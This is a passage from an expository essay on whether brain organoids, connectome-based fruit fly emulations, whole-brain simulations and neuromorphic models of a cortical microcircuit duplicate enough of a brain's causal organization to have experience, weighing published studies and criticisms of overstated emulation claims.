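Wood and colleagues give the most direct version of the biological argument. Heart organoids start to beat by themselves once they are mature enough. If brain organoids keep developing other features of a brain, they ask, why should consciousness be the exception? On their argument, scientists don't have to know how to build consciousness, only how to remove obstacles to growth, such as the lack of a blood supply.

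Wood and colleagues add that sceptics about organoids have been wrong before. Some researchers doubted that the processes of human brain development could take place outside an embryo, and organoids showed that they could. Wood and colleagues restrict their argument to organoids and assembloids with several regions, and don't claim that any existing organoid is conscious.

Heart muscle beats locally, so a heart organoid can beat without pumping blood around a body. Experience might be like beating, in which case mature tissue could be enough, or it might be like circulation, which requires the heart to be connected to other things in the right way. The heart comparison doesn't show which, and most of the theories in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* require particular relations between parts of a brain.

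Still, the argument fairly places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that organoids will never be conscious, however large and well organized they become. That claim needs some reason beyond their present immaturity. *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2024) takes a more careful position. It argues that current organoids don't fit any working definition of consciousness, but predicts that the question will become serious as they acquire closed-loop interaction with the world and connections to other organs.

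### What three theories would require

Owen and colleagues ask what an organoid would need to satisfy each of three theories of consciousness. For global workspace theory, it would need a workspace and specialized systems that share information through it, and it is hard to tell whether an organoid has these. We identify the brain's speech areas by their activity during speech, but an organoid doesn't speak, see or do anything else that would help us identify its parts. It is also unclear what information tissue without senses would broadcast.

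The temporal circuit hypothesis sets a condition that is even harder for an organoid to meet. It links consciousness to a continual shift between two brain networks, one concerned with the self and one with the surroundings. An organoid could have different networks that did the same jobs. But an isolated organoid has no access to its surroundings, and Owen and colleagues see no easy way to establish that it has a self.

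Integrated information theory is the most permissive of the three. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system's parts form a single causal whole, and implies that a system is conscious wherever Φ reaches a maximum. A few neurons with the right feedback could qualify, so an organoid probably could too, but so could many other things. Owen and colleagues point out that a kidney organoid would be conscious if it had the right maximum, although people don't generally worry about kidney organoids. Because the theory isn't a form of functionalism, someone who relies on it can't simply assume that a computer simulation of a conscious organoid would also be conscious.

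### Does consciousness require a history with a body?

Croxford and Bayne argue that isolated organoids fail to meet two conditions for experience that most theories should accept. They rely on such conditions because they think it is wrong to choose a favourite theory when none has general support.

One argument against consciousness in organoids is that only a brain with a history of having a body, and of sensing and acting, has a real chance of supporting consciousness. People can dream or hallucinate with little input, but their brains have had years of contact with the world. Croxford and Bayne compare this with reading. A creature that had never encountered written words might conceivably be able to read, but every actual reader has had plenty of practice. They also describe how activity from the senses and muscles prunes and strengthens a developing brain's connections. People born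 with cataracts in both eyes never gain normal vision if the cataracts are removed after the age of ten, whereas adults who developed cataracts later see normally as soon as they are removed.

If organizational invariance is true, having had a body can't in itself matter to experience. If a laboratory grew an exact isomorph of a conscious adult's brain, in a corresponding state, the isomorph would have the adult's experiences even though it had never had a body. Any requirement that a system have had a body must therefore rest on which kinds of organization can develop in a dish, and this is mostly how Croxford and Bayne argue for it. They also suggest that tissue is a genuine visual cortex only if it developed in a brain with a body. That may be the right way to use the term, but if the principle is true, whether the term applies makes no difference to experience.

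As a claim about development, the condition is plausible for complex experience but less so for simple experience. The people who had late cataract surgery have trouble with shapes and fine detail, but they do see. Their cases show that early deprivation changes later experience, but they don't show that a brain deprived of all input would have no experience at all.

The other condition is that a conscious system must have representations, states that stand for something. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone or something treats it as one. Croxford and Bayne argue that, in the same way, activity in an organoid represents nothing unless other parts of the system use it as a representation. A 3D-printed model of the brain's map of the body has the right shape but represents no body parts. Croxford and Bayne also doubt that an organoid could form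 a map "truly isomorphic" to a real one, since such maps need signals from the body to mature.

This argument fits well with organizational invariance, because whether one part uses another's signals depends on how the parts affect each other. Its weakness is that nobody has said exactly how much use is enough. The cortical end of Pașca's assembloid responds to signals that begin at the sensory end, which is at least a step toward using them. Croxford and Bayne's conclusion doesn't cover the Pong cultures either, because they exclude organoids with artificial senses or a computer interface.

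### Arguments for caution

Few of those who urge caution think that today's organoids are likely to be conscious. In 2019, Sawai and colleagues considered it highly unlikely, but said nobody could be confident it would remain so. They were impressed by an experiment in which Hideya Sakaguchi, a co-author, found groups of neurons from organoids that were active together. On one hypothesis, such groups are the basis of perception and memory. This is rather weak support, because neurons also fire together in deep sleep and during seizures. Sawai and colleagues also thought that no form of consciousness would appear without sensory input and motor output.

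Birch and Browning argued in 2021 that a working midbrain organoid would give grounds for reasonable suspicion that it is conscious, if Merker is right that the basis of consciousness is in the upper brainstem. Croxford and Bayne reply that this misreads Merker. In their view, his theory requires a midbrain that combines information about the body with information about the surroundings, and an isolated organoid has neither. The reply seems right about organoids with no inputs, but it would no longer hold if someone connected a midbrain organoid to sensory tissue.

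In 2022, Niikawa and colleagues proposed treating existing organoids as conscious for the time being. Croxford and Bayne object that the mere possibility of consciousness doesn't justify precautions, because some serious theories allow for consciousness in thermostats. They would take precautions only if consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly share. Croxford and Bayne think newborns and many animals meet this standard but isolated organoids don't.

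Milford and colleagues argue that if we accept the assumptions behind DishBrain, the neuron culture trained to play Pong, its design may risk creating artificial suffering. The training relies on input that the neurons will change their activity to avoid, so if the culture had any experience, that experience might well be unpleasant. But avoidance alone doesn't show that the culture has experience, so we would need independent evidence of it.

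### Research rules

Existing rules mostly treat organoids like other cultured human tissue. Wood and colleagues reported that, as of September 2025, the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempted them from some of its oversight procedures. The society's reason was that nothing known about their biology pointed to consciousness or an ability to feel pain. The German National Academy of Sciences also saw no immediate need for new rules. The research is growing, partly because organoids can replace some animal experiments. In September 2025, the US government announced an $87 million investment in organoids of all kinds (Undark, 2025).

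Several proposals would make the rules depend on consciousness. In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* (2019), Koplin and Savulescu suggested that ordinary stem cell rules should apply until organoids become conscious, with limits on research after that. In *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* (2020), Lavazza argued that researchers shouldn't experiment on organoids to study consciousness, since that would use a possibly conscious being merely as a means. This is hard to reconcile with Lavazza's later proposal to use organoids for that purpose.

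Rules of this kind need a way to tell when an organoid has become conscious, and there isn't one. *Consciousness and the ethics of human brain organoid research* argues that even if there were, what we can know about an organoid's consciousness wouldn't determine which protections it is due. One reason is that experience need not be good or bad for whoever has it. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* distinguishes plain sensory experience from experience that is pleasant or painful. If only pleasant or painful experience can make a life go better or worse, an organoid with only plain sensory experience would have no welfare for the law to protect.

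Regulators could instead base the rules on something they can check, such as what an organoid is connected to. Croxford and Bayne think there may be a strong case for precautions with organoids that have a robotic or computer interface, and with animals that carry implanted organoids. Researchers already implant human organoids in rodents' brains, where the host's blood vessels keep them alive. Owen and colleagues note that if a mouse with an implanted organoid is conscious, the organoid might become part of the physical basis of the mouse's experience.

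## How much of a brain's organization do partial brain emulations capture?

The best brain emulations reproduce an actual brain's wiring, neuron by neuron, but their simulated neurons are very simple. Organoids, by contrast, consist of real neurons whose wiring doesn't match any particular brain's. The fruit fly is the best case of emulation to examine, because researchers have mapped its whole brain, turned the map into a working model, tested the model against living flies and connected it to a virtual body.

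### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one image to the next. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed the connectome of an adult fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. In its simplest form, the map is a table with a row and a column for every neuron, and each entry gives the strength of one neuron's connection to another, which is zero in most cases.

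The map doesn't directly record whether a connection excites or inhibits, so researchers use machine learning to predict which transmitter each neuron releases. It also omits electrical synapses, or gap junctions, through which current passes straight from one cell to another. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that some neurons are connected both electrically and chemically, so a map of the chemical synapses misses many parallel pathways. The fly map captures one fly at one moment and doesn't show how its connections would change with experience. It also doesn't include neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) or how each neuron turns its inputs into an output.

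In the terms of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), a connectome shows the components and which ones affect which, but not the rules that determine their states. A connectome of the four-unit example would show that A receives signals from B and D, but not that A comes on only when exactly one of them was on. Ten on/off rules for A depend on both inputs, and each of the other three units could copy or reverse its input, so 80 automata share this wiring diagram. Knowing which connections excite would help, but if B and D both excited A, we still wouldn't know whether A needed one of them or both.

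Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin compared connectome-based predictions with recordings from cells in the fly's visual system. They found that cell types with some of the same connections didn't necessarily respond to similar things. Clandinin told The Transmitter that connectome-based simulations may provide a rough sketch of what a brain area does, but aren't reliable for individual cells.

### From synapse counts to spikes

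Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, supplied the missing rules by giving all 127,400 neurons in their model the same one. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a spiking cell. Input pushes its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. Two equations describe this:

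$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$ and $g_i$ is the effect of its recent input. The input fades quickly ($\tau$ = 5 milliseconds) and the voltage responds more slowly ($T$ = 20 milliseconds). When another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

$$w_{j,i} = 0.275 \text{ mV} \times s_j \times n_{j,i},$$

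where $n_{j,i}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is +1 if $j$ is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory.

Suppose an excitatory neuron with 100 synapses onto a resting neuron fires once. The resting neuron's input jumps by 27.5 millivolts, but it fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the second neuron does not fire. Two such spikes in quick succession would make it fire.

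The 0.275-millivolt value is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other values came from the connectome, the transmitter predictions or earlier research.

The model makes some drastic simplifications. It leaves out the shapes of neurons, and it treats the roughly 7% that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as ordinary excitatory cells, although these chemicals often act as modulators. No neuron fires without input, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

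### What the 91% measures

The team tested the model on two circuits, one for starting to feed and one for grooming the antennae. They switched on simulated sensory neurons, noted which other neurons responded, and then silenced or activated those neurons one at a time. In living flies, they used light to activate or silence the corresponding cells.

Some of the results are impressive. For example, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. It also correctly predicted that a class of taste neurons that researchers had associated with attraction would suppress feeding. The wiring mattered, since activating the sugar neurons always drove MN9 when the model used the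 real connection weights, but did so in only 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled weights.

These are also the right kind of tests for comparing causal organization, because activating and silencing neurons shows how they depend on one another, which recordings alone can't show.

The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check. These predictions were about things like whether a neuron responds to sugar, or whether silencing it reduces feeding, so the 91% doesn't measure how much of a fly's brain activity or behaviour the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

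Much of the score comes from a screen of 106 cell types that tested whether activating each type would lift the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 would, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 of them did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But only 14 cell types lifted the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm better indicates what the model can do. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this screen was 84%.

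The tests also covered very little of the brain. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons, or about 0.4%.

Most of the model's mistakes have identifiable causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but it doesn't activate MN9 in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which may allow the feeding circuit to become active. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also fails to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. When the team reduced Usnea's ability to process neuropeptides, a kind of signalling molecule that the model omits, the flies fed as if Usnea had been silent.

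The model tolerates some errors better than others. Making every synapse 30% stronger or weaker, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced accuracy only to 88% or 85%. But when the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Getting one kind of signal systematically wrong did far more damage than changing the strength of every synapse uniformly. Leaving out neuromodulators could easily be the more damaging kind of mistake.

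### The Eon demonstration

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate, with the activity of a simulated brain shown on the other side of the screen. The company's technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes it fairly clear what each part of the system did.

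The brain was mainly the model built by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and his colleagues. The body was NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation with 87 joints. The two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. Taste neurons in the brain model became active when the virtual fly touched sugar, and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae became active when virtual dust built up. To move the body, Eon read the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. The pair DNa01 and DNa02 controlled steering, oDN1 controlled forward speed, other descending neurons triggered grooming, and MN9 triggered feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons.

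The brain model didn't work out how to move the legs. Separate controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, turned a command such as "go forward" into steps. In a living fly, this is the job of about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's simulation doesn't include them. Eon Systems compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, and acknowledges choosing by hand how strongly each one affects the body. (A news report in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* instead states that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts.)

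Vision contributed even less. A separate model of the fly's visual system passed its activity to the brain model, but Eon calls it "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little influence on behaviour. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the neurons that light up in the video belong to this visual model, so the activity viewers saw wasn't what steered the fly.

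Eon's publicity claimed much more than its technical description did. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote, in a passage that Human Progress reprinted, of behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", and presented the result as a whole-brain emulation. He also wrote that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, which is its score on the proboscis screen. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* later gave 95% as the accuracy with which the virtual neurons' firing matched that of a real brain, which no experiment had measured.

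Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling it "a real uploaded animal". He added that nobody knows what its experience is, but that Eon takes seriously the possibility that it has some.

Many neuroscientists objected. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the brain model by making the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Since the body can already do all three, the video would look much the same. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer the term "embodied model".

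One of Eon's co-founders has instead called the simulation a "partial upload", and Andregg has also said that uploading comes in levels. According to the essay, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload by this standard, as is any model that uses anatomical wiring data. The word "partial" is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of incompleteness. The simulation is incomplete in extent because it leaves out the nerve cord, and in detail because it gives every neuron the same simple rule. Scanning the nerve cord would help with the missing extent, but every neuron would still follow the same rule.

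### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), from a laboratory at the University of Washington, made the most vivid criticism in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a virtual fly's body to a network based on the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a separate artificial network to turn the worm's motor activity into commands for the fly's six legs. The worm network's connections stayed fixed throughout.

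Brunton and colleagues used an artificial network to connect a worm's neural network to the legs of a model fly, which then walked very much like a real fly. They call the model scientifically meaningless. They think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

In comments that eLife published alongside *The digital sphinx*, the reviewers accepted its warning but found gaps in the argument for it. One pointed out that the team never tried a random or shuffled network. Another noted that worms move by rhythmic wriggling, so the worm's wiring might have contributed a useful rhythm. A third suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight, and asked how anyone could have discovered that the model was meaningless if its builders hadn't known from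 the start.

These criticisms concern what the worm's network contributed. Even if it supplied a rhythm, a worm's nervous system isn't organized like a fly's, so lifelike walking still doesn't imply a lifelike brain. The experiment differs from Eon's because it trained the link from brain to legs, while Eon Systems describes hand-chosen links to trained controllers. But in both cases, something outside the brain model was trained to produce walking. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

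Lifelike behaviour is good evidence of matching organization only if a system with the wrong organization would be unlikely to produce it. A virtual fly can walk with a worm's wiring, so walking is weak evidence. MN9's response to sugar is much better evidence, because it almost always disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, similarly argues that researchers should judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches the animal's, including when the animal isn't performing a task.

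### Larger brains

The largest simulations of mammalian brains have far more neurons than a fly's brain, but researchers don't have a neuron-by-neuron map of any whole mammalian brain to base them on.

In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives its size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. The program divides each neuron's branching shape into many compartments and calculates the flow of ions and the voltage in each. These neurons are much more realistic than those in Shiu's fly model, which each have a single voltage. An earlier model of part of the rat's cortex, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, has similarly detailed cells but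 only 4.2 million of them. The team estimated the mouse simulation's wiring from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. In the run that the institute describes, the cortex was in a resting state and had no body to control.

The largest simulation, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on a Chinese supercomputer. An earlier human-scale model had the same number of neurons but 47.8 trillion synapses. Like Shiu's fly, CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, but nobody has mapped the connections between individual neurons in a human brain. The team used brain scans to divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks, averaging about 870,000 neurons each, and to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect to neurons in another. The program draws the individual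 synapses at random.

The software can save memory by not storing the synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the software restarts a random number generator from the same value to recreate that neuron's connections. This works only because no particular synapse has to match one in a real person. Two connected neurons in the model don't correspond to any two connected neurons in a human brain.

Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, the way synapses change with activity, because they judged the biological evidence too limited to model it across a whole brain. Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggests that even real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible fairly soon, at least on large computer clusters. But more computing power won't provide data on how an actual brain's neurons are connected or how each one responds.

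### Does any of them match part of a brain?

| System | Extent | Cell detail | Wiring | Feedback with a body | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, Shiu and colleagues | Most of the brain, no nerve cord | Low | Measured, with predicted transmitters | None | None |
| Virtual fly, Eon Systems | Same, plus a separate visual model | Low | Mostly measured | Yes, through hand-chosen links and trained controllers | Largely missing |
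| Digital sphinx, Brunton and colleagues | Whole worm nervous system | Low | Measured | Yes, but with a fly's body and random sensory links | None in the worm network |
| Mouse cortex, Allen Institute | Cortex only | High | Inferred | None | None reported |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues | Whole brain by neuron count | Low | Inferred from scans, with random synapses | None | None |

No system in the table has both measured wiring and realistic cells, and an isomorph at the level of neurons would need both. Chalmers suggests that this level is probably fine-grained enough. A neuron-level description can ignore what happens inside a cell, but it must get the cell's response to its inputs right, so not every simple model of a neuron will do.

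So none of these systems is an isomorph of its whole target. Smaller parts might still match, but the most thoroughly tested one, the fly's feeding circuit, doesn't, even if we treat each cell type as a single unit that is either active or silent. A CSA's rules have to hold for every combination of states, and activating Phantom has different effects in the fly and the model. An accuracy of 91%, or even 99%, would be excellent for a scientific model, but it wouldn't make the model an isomorph.

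The emulation of the grooming circuit may come closer to matching the brain's organization. If we count two groups of antennal neurons and the four main cell types downstream, and treat each as active or silent, the circuit has 2⁶ = 64 states. The experiments tested only a few of these, so we don't know whether the rules match in the rest. The match is convincing if we describe the system even more coarsely, saying only that sugar triggers feeding and bitterness prevents it. But a one-line computer program can have that organization too, and hardly anyone thinks such a program has experience.

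Even a perfect emulation of a fly would have experience only if flies do, and it is much less certain that flies have experience than that people or mice do. If Barron and Klein are right that insects meet Merker's condition for experience, Eon's virtual fly is still a poor candidate for it, since the virtual fly has essentially no hunger or other internal state and its vision barely affects what it does.

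We know that people have experience, but CerebroSim, the human simulation, doesn't copy any person's wiring, so the principle of organizational invariance gives us no reason to think that it has experience too.

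## What do neuromorphic copies of a cortical microcircuit duplicate?

Engineers can now run a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex more than twenty times faster than living cortex. The model has roughly the right number of neurons and synapses, and its neurons fire at plausible rates. But its wiring matches real cortex only in some averages and is otherwise random, so it isn't a copy of any actual piece of cortex.

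### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

A cortical microcircuit is the network of neurons below a small patch of the cortex's surface. Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers, and the cells in these layers connect in a broadly similar pattern across different areas and species. According to *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, the human cortex has about a thousand times the volume of the mouse cortex but nearly the same local structure, and the areas for sight, hearing and planning movement look very similar. Many neuroscientists therefore suspect that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, often called the canonical microcircuit.

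Neuroscientists disagree about how literally to take the idea that the cortex repeats one circuit. The circuit is not identical everywhere, since the motor cortex has hardly any layer 4. Nuno da Costa and Kevan Martin accept the idea of a common circuit, but they pointed out in 2010 that nobody had seen the anatomy of a repeating column. Modellers tend to take the idea more literally. In a 2018 paper on the neuromorphic hardware SpiNNaker, for example, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues describe the microcircuit as a "unit cell" that repeats across the cortex.

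### The Potjans–Diesmann model

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann developed the best-known model of this unit cell and published the standard version in 2014. In a 2011 preprint, *The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features*, they argued that previous models fired at the wrong rates because their wiring data were incomplete. They combined recordings from pairs of neurons in slices of rat and cat cortex with reconstructions of neurons in a cat's visual cortex, so the resulting circuit isn't that of any one species.

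The microcircuit model covers a square millimetre of cortex because a network of that size includes more than 85% of the synapses its neurons receive from nearby cells. A network of 10,000 neurons would include only about 20%. The edge of the patch is a practical choice and doesn't follow any boundary in the tissue.

The full specification is in *Model description*, by INM-6, the German institute that maintains the model. The model has 77,169 neurons in four layers, because it combines layers 2 and 3 and omits layer 1, which contains few neurons. Each layer has an excitatory and an inhibitory population, making eight in all. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, like those in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, and all have the same threshold and time constants.

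A table of 64 probabilities determines the wiring, with one for each combination of sending and receiving population. Here are the values for layers 2/3 and 4:

| Receiving population | From 2/3 excitatory | From 2/3 inhibitory | From 4 excitatory | From 4 inhibitory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 excitatory | 10.1% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 8.2% |
| 2/3 inhibitory | 13.5% | 13.7% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 excitatory | 0.8% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 13.5% |
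| 4 inhibitory | 6.9% | 0.3% | 7.9% | 16.0% |

An excitatory neuron in layer 4 has a 4.4% chance of connecting to any given excitatory neuron in layer 2/3, while the chance in the other direction is only 0.8%. The program converts each probability into a total number of synapses, about 20 million for the 4.4% figure. It then picks the sending and receiving neuron of each synapse at random from the two populations, regardless of position within the patch. The whole model has about 300 million synapses, and their strengths never change.

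Each neuron also receives background input that stands in for the rest of the brain. In the original version, this input is random spikes, as if from 1,500 to 2,900 distant neurons that each fire eight times a second. By comparison, an average neuron has about 3,900 synapses from inside the model. INM-6's current version replaces the random spikes with a constant current, which is easier to compute and has little effect on the firing statistics.

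In the preprint, excitatory neurons fired about 0.9 times a second in layer 2/3, 4.5 in layer 4, 7.6 in layer 5 and 1.1 in layer 6. These rates are two to three times those recorded in the touch-sensing cortex of awake rats, but the layers rank in the same order. The result depends on which types of neuron some pathways in the table target. The connections from layer 2/3 back to layer 4 mostly reach inhibitory neurons, and those in three other pathways probably do too. When Potjans and Diesmann made these four pathways favour excitatory neurons instead, firing rates rose sharply.

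The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland built a more detailed model, which Henry Markram and colleagues published in 2015. It is a digital reconstruction of a small volume of a rat's touch-sensing cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. Its neurons have realistic branching shapes and many different electrical types, so it represents single cells far better than the Potjans–Diesmann model does. But the team estimated the wiring mainly from where the branches of neighbouring cells came close enough to touch, so it isn't a map of one rat's connections either.

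### From twenty times slower to twenty times faster

The Potjans–Diesmann model has become a standard test for neuromorphic hardware because it is the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic connection probability. Van Albada and colleagues were the first to run the full model on SpiNNaker, a machine that the University of Manchester built from many small, low-power processors. SpiNNaker was designed for time steps of 1 millisecond, but the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and the machine ran it 20 times slower than real time.

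Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, ran the simulation in real time by assigning different tasks, such as updating neurons and handling incoming spikes, to different processors, and kept it running for 12 hours. *neuroAIx-Framework* then presented a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips that ran 20 times faster than real time. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) set the current record of 22.7 times real time in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. At that speed, a day of cortical activity takes about an hour to simulate. They used four Graphcore processors, which are designed for machine learning and aren't neuromorphic.

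Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review most of these systems and also cover BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg. Unlike the others, it uses physical analogue circuits for its neurons instead of calculating their voltages. It runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but only a scaled-down version of the model fits on it.

| System | Speed relative to living cortex | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
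|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, van Albada and colleagues | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| SpiNNaker, Rhodes and colleagues | 1 | about 600 |
| *neuroAIx-Framework* | 20 | 48 |
| BrainScaleS, scaled-down model | 10,000 | less than 12 |
| Graphcore processors, Schöfmann and colleagues | 22.7 | 13 |

A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike to one neuron. The energy figures are only roughly comparable, because Schöfmann and colleagues counted only the energy used by the processors, while the SpiNNaker teams measured the whole system at the wall socket. A synaptic event in a biological brain uses less than a thousandth of a nanojoule.

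SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, should handle much larger networks. By June 2025, TU Dresden had completed a SpiNNaker2 machine meant to simulate up to five billion neurons in real time, according to *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (NEST Conference, 2025).

Speed makes no difference to causal organization as Chalmers defines it, because a combinatorial-state automaton specifies which state follows which but not how long each step takes. Speed would matter if the chip exchanged signals with living tissue, because their timing would have to match. There is a separate dispute about whether a processor that simulates many neurons one after another preserves their causal organization.

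### Same statistics, different wiring

Researchers usually check a new implementation by comparing it with NEST, a well-tested simulator for ordinary computers. They compare how often neurons fire, how irregular the intervals between spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons fire together. They can't expect individual spikes to match, because small numerical differences soon change which neurons fire and when. Senk and colleagues say the distributions of these three measures should at least visibly overlap with those from the reference simulation.

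Two networks can meet this standard even if they are wired differently. Schöfmann and colleagues compared their simulation with a NEST run that used a different random seed, so the individual connections didn't match. Senk and colleagues recommend averaging over ten seeds to cover a range of "microscopically different" networks. They also report that giving every synapse between two populations the same average strength leaves the correlations unchanged.

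INM-6's method for shrinking the model is an even clearer case. Suppose we keep only a quarter of each neuron's synapses and double their strengths. The neuron's input still fluctuates as much as before, because its variance is proportional to the number of synapses times the square of their strength, and ¼ × 2² = 1. The average input from the synapses falls by half, since ¼ × 2 = ½, but a constant current can replace the missing half. The neuron will then fire at about the same rate with three-quarters of its synapses gone.

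The tests measure what the model's builders wanted to reproduce, so none of this is a flaw in them. But a functional isomorph has to match the original unit by unit, and equal connection probabilities don't guarantee that, as a small example shows.

Take four units, P, Q, R and S, each of which copies the previous state of one other unit. In the first network they form a ring: Q copies P, R copies Q, S copies R, and P copies S. In the second they form two pairs, with P and Q copying each other and R and S copying each other. Both networks have 4 of the 12 possible connections between different units, so the connection probability is one-third in each. Every unit also has one input and one output. If only P is on at the start, this happens:

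| Step | Ring (PQRS) | Two pairs (PQRS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 2 | 0010 | 1000 |
| 3 | 0001 | 0100 |
| 4 | 1000 | 1000 |

A quarter of the units are on at any time in both networks. The pulse reaches every unit in the ring but never reaches R or S in the second network. No relabelling of the units turns one network into the other, so they aren't isomorphs.

Comparing individual firing rates would reveal this difference, because R and S never fire in the second network. But if P and R are both on at the start, both networks alternate between 1010 and 0101, and their recordings are identical. In a network of 77,169 neurons, most random differences in wiring average out, so two random networks built from the same table pass the same tests even though almost all of their individual connections differ.

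Real circuits may also have structure that the averages don't capture. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* compared the Blue Brain reconstruction with random networks of the same size and connection probability. The reconstruction contained far more cliques (groups of neurons all connected to one another) than the random networks did.

### Is a statistical match enough?

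If experience depends only on broad features of a brain's organization, as the differences between people's brains suggest, the right statistics might be enough.

The statistics the model matches are not specific to conscious brains, or even to layered cortex. Potjans and Diesmann point out that much simpler random networks without layers also fire irregularly and with little coordination. Anyone who thinks this firing pattern is sufficient for experience would have to attribute experience to those networks too.

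We could describe the model as eight components, one for each population, with firing rates as their states. Two randomly wired versions would then have nearly the same organization. But Senk and colleagues note that equations that don't represent individual neurons can reproduce the averages and correlations of the populations' activity, so a very small program would match the model at this level of detail too. The description is also too coarse by Chalmers's standard, since it wouldn't determine what a person could do. Two people who had learned to recognize different faces could have the same average activity in their visual areas.

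### Could it match some possible piece of cortex?

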